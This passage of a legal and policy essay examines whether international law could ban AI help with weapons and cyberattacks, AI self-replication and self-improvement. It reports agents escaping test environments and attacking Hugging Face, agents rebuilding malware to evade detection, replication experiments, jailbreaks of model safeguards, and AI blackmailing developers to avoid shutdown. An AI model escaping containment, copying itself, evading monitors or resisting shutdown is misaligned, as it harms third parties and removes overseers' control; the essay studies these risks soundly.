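The same documents also support the case against. When governments ask for new standards and institutions, they imply that the law does not yet require what they want. They agree about human control partly because each can decide what the phrase means, and the four national versions suggest that they would decide differently. There is almost no state practice on the most dangerous capabilities, and the government with the most leading developers opposes constraints on building them. The 24 states are about one in eight UN members, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms begin to tip.

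As of December 2026, no ban specific to AI meets either of the two requirements for customary law, so the case against is clearly stronger as a description of current law. The case for is better as a forecast, and it applies to some red lines more than others. Governments would find it easiest to turn a principle into a rule where they already have a legal duty to build on, as they do for biological weapons. They have no such duty for automated AI research, where the American objection is strongest.

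## AI help with weapons and cyberattacks

According to Schwab and colleagues, AI help with weapons and AI help with cyberattacks are both among the six subjects on which the Global Call's workshops found agreement. A ban on AI help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is much more likely to become binding, however, because every government already has a legal duty to keep those weapons out of private hands, and the ban might need little new law. Governments have no comparable duty for cyberattacks, which many of them carry out themselves.

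### What counts as uplift

Weapons uplift is help from an AI system that makes someone materially more able to build or use a weapon. Its size depends on what the person could have done without the system. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, measures uplift "relative to public tools alone", which in practice meant a search engine. By this measure, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

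Other developers use a different baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with Kimi K3, which people could already use. This comparison shows how much danger one more release adds. But if every developer compared its new model with the latest rival model, each could truthfully report no uplift while the help available to everyone kept growing. A legal limit would therefore need a fixed baseline.

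A red line would also have to specify whose abilities the AI's help is measured against. In a test, Amazon asked people with a little relevant education to plan attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. A trained biologist starts much closer to a working weapon, so a rule written around novices might miss the help that matters most to a biologist.

### What the weapons treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. A government that used an AI model to design a biological weapon would break the ban in Article I, just as it would if it used any other laboratory tool.

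Article III forbids members to transfer these weapons to anyone or to help others acquire them. Its ban on assistance mentions only states and international organizations, though the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, summarizes it as a promise not to assist "anyone". Members have largely closed this gap by agreeing at review conferences that the article also covers recipients within states. But Article III binds governments, so a private developer that helped terrorists would not by itself put its government in breach.

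Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This plainly covers a terrorist cell at home, but less clearly covers a company at home that helps a cell abroad, because the article does not mention assistance.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Members promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). In *Information About the Convention*, NACWC interprets this as covering help to individuals and groups as well as states. Members must also forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. A member must therefore make it illegal for any AI developer it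 hosts to help anyone build a chemical weapon.

Both treaties define the forbidden weapons largely by purpose, since vaccine makers need dangerous germs and factories need toxic chemicals. This lets the treaties cover inventions their drafters never imagined, including a toxin designed by AI, but it also makes many kinds of help hard to judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for biology that could serve medicine or weapons. In one, a grant application proposed altering a virus in ways that might help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic could read many of the researchers' conversations and still did not assert that they intended harm. A prosecutor would probably find intent just as hard to prove.

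### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, 2024). It binds all UN members, including those outside the weapons treaties, because they agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the council's decisions. The council can therefore create a universal duty without a new treaty or decades of practice. Some governments complained in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for everyone, but Chatham House concludes that a council resolution must be treated as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the matter.

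The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) puts three main duties on each state:

- It must not support private groups or individuals who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- It must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against anyone who makes or acquires such weapons, attempts to do so or assists in it.
- It must control related materials, equipment and technology, including their export.

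An AI company is a private actor too, so the second duty requires its government to outlaw assistance by the company. The third duty might require controls on the model itself, but under the resolution, technology is "related" only if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it, so a government that leaves AI models off its list can say it has nothing to control.

Nicolini's claim, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technology seems too strong. The resolution mentions technology, and UNICRI (2024), a UN research institute on crime and justice, says national controls should cover intangible transfers and include catch-all clauses, which typically let officials stop an unlisted export that they believe is going to a weapons programme. The harder problems are deciding which AI items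 to control and checking what the recipient will do with them, both of which Kim (2024) identifies. A general-purpose model has a huge number of users, and almost all of them want it for something other than weapons.

Several gaps remain even if every state carries out the resolution. Criminal law usually punishes an accomplice only for knowing or intentional help, and a company whose model answers a disguised question may not know it is helping. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer never sees users' conversations with the model. Export controls often exempt technology that is already public.

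The resolution also leaves out radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against them in 1979, but it was never adopted. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers such devices but binds only the states that have joined it.

None of these texts specifies how much help is too much, which is their largest gap. *Resolution 1540* forbids assistance, but a model can give the same explanation of basic microbiology to many students and to a terrorist.

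Human rights law might fill part of the gap. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to guard against AI threats even when private companies develop the systems. This duty would apply whatever the company intended. But a state owes human rights duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction, so the argument is weaker when the likely victims live elsewhere.

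### A group in another country

Suppose a company in country A runs an AI model, and a group in country B uses it to plan a biological weapon. The group disguises its purpose and gets material help from the model. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Country B has breached Article IV and Resolution 1540 if it had no law against what the group did, or never seriously enforced one. If its police were looking for such groups and missed this one, it has probably breached neither. The International Court of Justice has interpreted a similar duty, to prevent genocide, as requiring states to use all means reasonably available to them, but not to succeed.

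Whether Country A has broken international law depends on its own laws and on what its officials did and knew. International law normally treats a company's conduct as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it, so A has not itself assisted the group. A has breached Resolution 1540 if its law allowed companies to give such help. It may also be responsible if officials found out and let the help continue, because the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. But if A had a suitable law and nobody there knew about the group, A has probably breached nothing and the company may have committed no crime, even though the group got help.

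An AI red line could close this gap by requiring A to act earlier. A would make developers test for material uplift before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report what they found. If A learned of the group, it would warn B and make the company cut off the group's access. According to Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the resolution requires states to criminalize possession of weapons materials wherever the possessor is. This reading would also let A prosecute the group's members, but other governments could dispute it because the resolution's text does not mention location.

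If the company had published the model's weights, A could not cut off access, and no company would have a record of the conversations. To be effective, any duty would have to apply before publication.

A similar case has occurred with conventional weapons. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to governments and other companies, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Resolution 1540 probably did not apply, because it covers missiles only if they are "specially designed" to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

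### How much current models help

The largest laboratory trial found no clear uplift from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The group with AI was no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Novices with AI tended to get further, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models.

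A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, makes the result less reassuring. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed a computer-based planning step, but only 29 entered the laboratory with a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice at the planning step, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. It did not test whether novices do better with the newer models.

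Uplift is much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The groups were small, with 10 people doing the written tasks and 47 the programming tasks, and a correct answer does not guarantee a working experiment. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that many people take too much comfort from that last point, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

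Gupta and colleagues ran the widest study, in which 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used Amazon's model. The study found that the model gave material help only with radiological weapons, the only one of the four types that Resolution 1540 doesn't cover. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are informed guesses about what would have worked. Amazon then added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

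Reflection tested plans for a single pathogen and concluded that neither its model nor Kimi K3 materially helped novices. It conceded that the results of its small trial were not statistically significant, and a trial too small to detect an effect is poor evidence that there is none. Anthropic is more cautious and reports that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain", so it has restricted them.

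Developers set their own thresholds, and small choices can change how many violations are found. Amazon counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. It also checked whether experts rated at least 10 percent of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's. The model reached that threshold in all four domains, with 69 percent for chemical weapons. A government that used the second test as its red line would have found four violations, compared with one under the first test.

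Amazon chose the 10 percent figure after discussion with experts, and other companies have chosen differently. A treaty body could set the standard with less of a conflict of interest, since no company would be setting it for its own product.

### Why cyberattacks are different

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Among other things, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. The norms are explicitly voluntary, and remained so when all UN members endorsed them again in 2021. Older law still applies, so a cyberattack that killed people could be an unlawful use of force.

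The main existing treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which requires its parties to outlaw breaking into computers. It also covers hacking tools, but only those designed mainly for crime and supplied with criminal intent, so it excludes general-purpose AI models.

The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* considers the resolution as a model for accountability in cyberspace. The council could order states to act against criminal hackers. But governments had mostly renounced chemical and biological weapons before the resolution required them to keep those weapons from non-state groups, and few have renounced hacking. Anthropic describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used AI to target more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware,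 AI agents rebuilt the malware until the software no longer detected it. Other major powers also spy through computers, and international law does not clearly forbid espionage. The practice of the states most specially affected therefore counts against a general ban on AI help with hacking.

Defenders also need the same skills as attackers, so a model that could not find security flaws could not help anybody fix them. A security tester and a thief look for the same weaknesses, and often the only difference is that the tester has the owner's permission. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the victim companies.

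AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first sixteen days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches reported in October probably involved AI.

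The rise gives governments a reason to cooperate, but it does not make a red line easier to draw. The British agency found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that attackers often relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access. A ban on the most capable systems would miss most of this activity, while a lower limit would cover ordinary products. Anthropic describes one theft in which AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models.

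A narrower rule might work better. Even governments that disagree about spying could forbid anyone to use AI to attack hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. Because this rule would ban a use of AI, states would still have to work out who was responsible for each attack.

### The six tests applied

| Test | AI help with biological and chemical weapons | AI help with cyberattacks |
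|---|---|---|
| Clear | Partly: the weapons are illegal, but no level of help is agreed | No: permission often separates attack from defence |
| Visible | Partly: testers can examine models and hosts can detect misuse | Partly: victims see the damage but often not who caused it |
| Cheap to keep | Yes, for most states | No |
| Several grounds | Yes | Partly: mainly for attacks on civilian services |
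| Existing duty | Yes | Partly: voluntary norms and criminal law |
| No steady objection | Yes, so far | No: major powers dispute binding rules and keep using the capability |

The weapons line does better mainly because almost every government has already promised not to have biological or chemical weapons, so it loses no military option when AI companies refuse to help build them. Governments can support the line out of religious horror of poison, concern for civilians or fear of terrorists, and even a dictator with neither of the first two motives has reason to fear a plague. The ban on blinding lasers formed under similar conditions, and the weapons line is also backed by two treaties and a binding resolution.

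Compliance would still deprive biologists of some useful help. Countries whose companies publish model weights would lose the most, because a strict rule might stop some releases altogether. Any persistent objections would probably be to limits on open models rather than to the principle.

AI could make some weapons programmes easier to detect. Anthropic points out that governments and UN panels used to piece together such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a company that hosts a model may see the work as it happens. This could partly make up for the lack of inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention. But Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biological cases, so readers of its report could not hold any government to account. Inspectors of AI models would also face a version of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, because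 a detailed test of the weapons information a model can provide could teach someone to build a weapon.

Existing norms already forbid deliberate help with biological or chemical weapons, but states have not agreed on a limit to how much help a model may give, or on a duty to test for it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could establish both without amending the treaty, by agreeing on how to interpret Articles III and IV. Their next review conference is due in 2027, after a last working session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to CBW Events (2026). The working group's chair has already raised the use of AI to design new viruses, but CBW Events also reports that delegates struggled in August to formally confirm what they had agreed on informally.

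The OPCW, which runs chemical weapons inspections, has had an expert group examine AI, including signs of misuse (OPCW, 2026). The Security Council could move faster by extending Resolution 1540 to AI models, which would bind every UN member at once. But the United States and China could each veto that, and they host most of the companies it would restrict.

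## Autonomous replication, self-improvement and loss of control

A ban on AI help with weapons can build on treaties that already outlaw the weapons, but no treaty outlaws an AI system that copies itself, designs its own successor or escapes its operators. Supporters of a ban on such systems mainly argue that no government, whatever its beliefs, wants AI that nobody can stop.

### An event, a way of doing research and an outcome

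Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running without human authorization. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) specifies that a full copy includes the model's weights, the application code around them and the software environment in which they run. Replication happens at a particular time on particular machines, so an investigator can in principle find the copy and prove the breach. Deciding what counts as authorized is harder. In one of the report's tests, agents have the job of balancing the load on an AI service, and an agent might copy itself simply to do that job well.

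Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable successors with little or no human direction. It is a way of doing research that a company can adopt gradually, so no single moment marks the breach of a red line. A company may let AI write its code, then choose experiments, and then decide which results to build on. A law would have to set the limit at some point in that progression, and most of the evidence that a company had passed it would be inside the company.

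Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. It could follow from replication or self-improvement, or from an agent in a single data center disabling its own off switch. A ban on losing control would target the actual danger but would be almost useless as a criminal law, because if the loss were permanent, people might be unable to enforce it. States could at least enforce bans on replication and self-improvement before control is lost.

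### How well AI systems can copy themselves

In 2025 the best-known test, RepliBench, measured the steps of replication separately. Newer experiments combine them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told an agent to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 percent. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Qwen models copying themselves succeeded in up to 33 percent of runs.

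Air and colleagues also started one Qwen model on a machine in Canada with a single prompt and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it spread to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each copy attacking the next machine. Every target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the agents were following instructions. The experiment shows what the models can do against weak targets, but it is little evidence of whether they would try it unprompted.

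In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an agent into an isolated virtual network. The agent used a model small enough to run on one graphics chip. Individual attacks often failed, but copies of the agent kept trying until one worked. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 percent in what appears to be the same experiment, where the agent had ready-made tools for the copying steps.

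The newest results concern cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, could do the whole sequence in a simplified test. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines on an isolated network in four of five runs, and seven machines in the other. This was not quite self-replication, because GLM-5.2 was spreading a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than itself.

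Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A self-copying system on household devices would be slow. The researchers split a model across fifteen television boxes costing $55 each, and it produced about one word fragment every two and a half seconds. They calculated that two million infected boxes, the size of one real criminal network, would supply about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. That is tiny by AI companies' standards, but nobody could switch the network off from a central point. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic, where both researchers work, advises people to make devices harder to infect and to prepare for self-copying systems that are "here to stay".

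As this ability grew, companies loosened their own limits on it. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release. The companies may have had good reasons, but a government that wanted a lasting limit could not rely on these policies.

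### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to beat a common test of hacking skill.

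On 28 July the British government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. In ten of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic has also announced that its models broke out of test environments.

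None of these developers wanted its agents to attack outsiders, and for a time none of them knew it was happening. This was a small-scale loss of control that people then reversed. But the agents were reportedly hacking to get a test result, so a law against replication and self-improvement might not have covered what they did. If governments want to prevent incidents like these, they also need a rule about containment, such as one that bars developers from testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet. Even that may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will solve the problem.

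### Would every government want a ban?

The case for a universal ban has three premises: no state gains from a system that nobody controls, the reasons for the ban do not depend on any particular belief system, and only a few states are specially affected, so only a few have to agree.

Governments usually have to decide whether to accept some risk of losing control of an AI system in return for an advantage over a rival, even though it is hard to dispute that nobody gains from an uncontrolled system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American official who believes this might prefer a small chance of disaster to a near certainty of losing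 the lead, and a Chinese official might well reason the same way.

Self-spreading software also has military value. In 2017 the NotPetya worm, which Britain and the United States blamed on the Russian military, damaged companies far beyond its apparent target, Ukraine. Air and colleagues point out that an AI worm could find flaws in unfamiliar systems and adapt as defenders responded. A military that released one would probably believe it could control the worm. If a ban covered only copying "without human authorization", releasing the worm on a general's order would comply with the ban, even if nobody could stop the worm afterwards.

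The premise that agreement does not require a shared creed is better supported. At a Vatican conference in July 2026, Nobel laureates, AI company experts and leaders of several faiths agreed on the Rome Declaration, which calls for measures to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 reached a similar position by drawing on Cold War history, and the UN's human rights chief reached it on human rights grounds. None of them speaks for a government.

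People disagree much more about how likely the disaster is. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June of catastrophic harm, caused either by AI systems themselves or by people misusing them. In a 2023 survey that the draft treaty cites, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. The majority put it lower, and the American government has said that worries about control do not justify a pause. The disagreement is likely to last because, although anyone can test whether a model replicates itself, no test can show what a self-improving model's successors would be like before somebody builds them.

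The number of states that matter depends on the ban. Self-improvement at the frontier needs huge numbers of chips, and the United States and China have most of the leading developers. Replication no longer has that limit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others can check their findings because the model's weights are public. Any country whose people can download such a model, or whose homes contain insecure devices, could be the source of a replicating system or its victim.

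Companies have also begun to automate the research that a limit on self-improvement would restrict. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and executives warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that they "could be close to automating AI research". Companies would find this automation harder to give up than states found blinding lasers, which hardly anyone was using, because it already makes their work faster. Still, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing this research. Many of the people whom a limit would slow down might therefore accept it if it also applied to their rivals.

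### The duty not to harm other states

No rule of international law mentions self-copying AI, but an old one covers dangerous activities whose effects cross borders. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms and forests in the US state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be proved by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

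The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The court reasoned that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

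This duty requires due diligence. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but it is not liable for every accident. The court explained the standard in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* sets out the elements. A state needs effective laws, procedures and enforcement. It must seek scientific information about the risk, and new knowledge can raise the standard expected of it. It should take precautions, assess the likely effects of particular projects, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state has to do, and for climate change the court called the standard "stringent".

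Foster stresses that the duty is customary, so it binds states that have left the climate treaties or never joined them. The court described a separate duty to cooperate. States do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action.

Suppose an agent escapes from a company in one country and spreads through hospitals in another. By analogy with the climate opinion, the first country should have had a law on containing such agents, a regulator able to enforce it and a way to warn its neighbours. Before July 2026 its government might have argued that the escape was unforeseeable, but that defence would be much weaker after the Hugging Face attack and the published replication tests. Britain would have been in a more awkward position if the agents at the AI Security Institute had caused serious harm abroad, because the institute is part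 of the government.

The analogy has limits, because the advisory opinion is not binding and concerns the environment. Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace, and the UN norm that repeats it there is voluntary. Most importantly, due diligence is a duty to take care, so a government with good laws and competent inspectors could let a company build a self-improving system and still comply. States could use the duty as a foundation for a ban, but they would have to add the prohibition themselves.

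### The argument from precaution

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues that states already have a legal obligation to mitigate the risk of human extinction from AI. Experts disagree on the probability but generally accept that it is above zero, and the harm would be total and irreversible. Under the precautionary principle, states should not put off preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible results. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law and concludes that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it requires governments to regulate AI.

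States usually owe human rights duties only to people within their own jurisdiction. That limit matters little here, because extinction would kill those people too.

But lawyers have long disputed the legal status of the precautionary principle. The United States has preferred to call it an approach rather than a principle, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was customary law. The climate opinion only partly supports the three scholars' argument, because precaution in that opinion is part of due diligence, not a separate duty to act.

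A probability above zero is also a very low threshold, because many kinds of research carry some chance of catastrophe. Refusing to develop a technology has risks too, such as leaving diseases uncured. Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. The scholars can answer that extinction is a special case because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. That is a good answer if the probability of extinction is appreciable, but they still need to estimate that probability.

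Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to mitigate risk, which a government could claim to have met by requiring tests and incident reports, without prohibiting self-improvement. The UN human rights office goes further for some uses. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it recommends that states refrain from or prohibit deploying AI in settings such as policing and the military if they cannot effectively mitigate the risks.

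### Calls to limit self-improvement

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on international red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also called for independent checks (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*).

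A week later Türk published an open letter. He welcomed a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also supported by leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, for companies to pace their work and submit to outside evaluation. But he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026). He wanted host countries to verify what AI systems can do and make companies report serious incidents. He urged the United States and China to align their approaches so that neither attracted developers by lowering its standards. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe.

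On 24 September three civil society groups, including two organisers of the Global Call, made the same demand in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They pointed out that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want an authority with the power to enforce it, even on systems that a company uses only internally, because a company could automate its research for a long time without releasing anything.

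Both Türk and the civil society groups ask for a limit only until self-improvement is safe, which is strictly speaking a moratorium, not a red line. A moratorium suits a treaty better than customary law because negotiators can write an end date or a condition for ending it into the treaty. Customary law has no such clauses.

### How states could check and end a limit

A limit on self-improvement would require a lot of checking, as the draft superintelligence treaty shows. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

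To enforce these limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about half its normal peak, then 16 chips would need

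10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

to reach the upper limit, or about four years. They would reach the lower one in about two weeks. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore break the rules on approval quite easily, but could hardly train a forbidden model before better methods or inspectors overtook it.

Counting chips does not stop people from finding better AI methods, and self-improving AI would find such methods itself. The treaty would therefore also restrict research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are its weakest part, because a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data center. The proposal acknowledges that inspection might leak sensitive information, a difficulty that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control. The hope is that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually show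 what a chip is doing without an inspector present. Brakel, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, wants governments to invest in such hardware now.

The same system would do little about replication. Zhou and Freeman's tests included Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained by Meta on about 15 trillion word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per fragment, or about 7 × 10²³ in total for this model. The treaty would allow a training run of that size with approval, and millions of copies of the model already exist. Checking a ban on replication would depend more on testing models before anyone publishes their weights, on cloud companies noticing unexplained copies, and on governments warning one another quickly.

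States also need to know how a limit on self-improvement would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early. An AI agreement also needs such a definition, because its members expect to resume development one day and companies will push hard to have the conditions for resuming declared fulfilled.

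Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development would be safe, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data center took that long, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. This is short compared with the notice periods in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Four months may be realistic, but a member that had quietly prepared to leave could do so before others could build anything new.

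### Prospects for a ban on replication

The Global Call gives as an example a ban on systems *able* to copy themselves. Such a ban has probably come too late, because people can already download models that do this against weak targets, and no government can recall those models.

A ban on the act is much more promising. States could forbid anyone to build, instruct or knowingly allow an AI system to copy itself onto computers without their owners' consent. The owner's consent is a clearer standard than "human authorization", and using it would also cover a worm that a general had ordered. Most countries already punish breaking into computers, governments have a duty to prevent serious harm to their neighbours, and complying would burden legitimate developers very little. The rule would therefore pass most of the six tests. Criminals would break it, but private crimes do not undo a customary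 rule, just as piracy has not undone the ban on piracy.

States that value the ability to carry out cyberattacks are the main obstacle. They might insist on an exception for military operations, and if several of them did so openly, the rule could end up requiring states only to restrain private actors. This narrower rule would still be worth having, and governments could establish it sooner by stating publicly that the existing duty of due diligence covers self-copying AI, because such statements are evidence of what they accept as law.

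### Prospects for a limit on self-improvement

A general ban on self-improvement is unlikely to become customary law soon. Nobody has defined when assistance becomes automation, outsiders can't easily detect a breach, and companies benefit from the practice every day. The United States has also objected to constraints of this kind, and its opposition might be enough to prevent a rule.

An agreement between the United States and China is a more plausible route, and other states could join later. The Rome Declaration's narrower wording might help. It opposes full automation without the means to monitor and halt it, so companies that had those means could keep using AI in research. Developers who say they want to pace the technology would find that hard to oppose in principle. Inspectors could test whether a company can halt an automated project, which is easier than deciding how much of the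 research AI had done. The agreement would last only as long as both governments thought the other was complying, like the modus vivendi Rawls described, but it could allow time to find out whether self-improvement can be made safe.

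## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions

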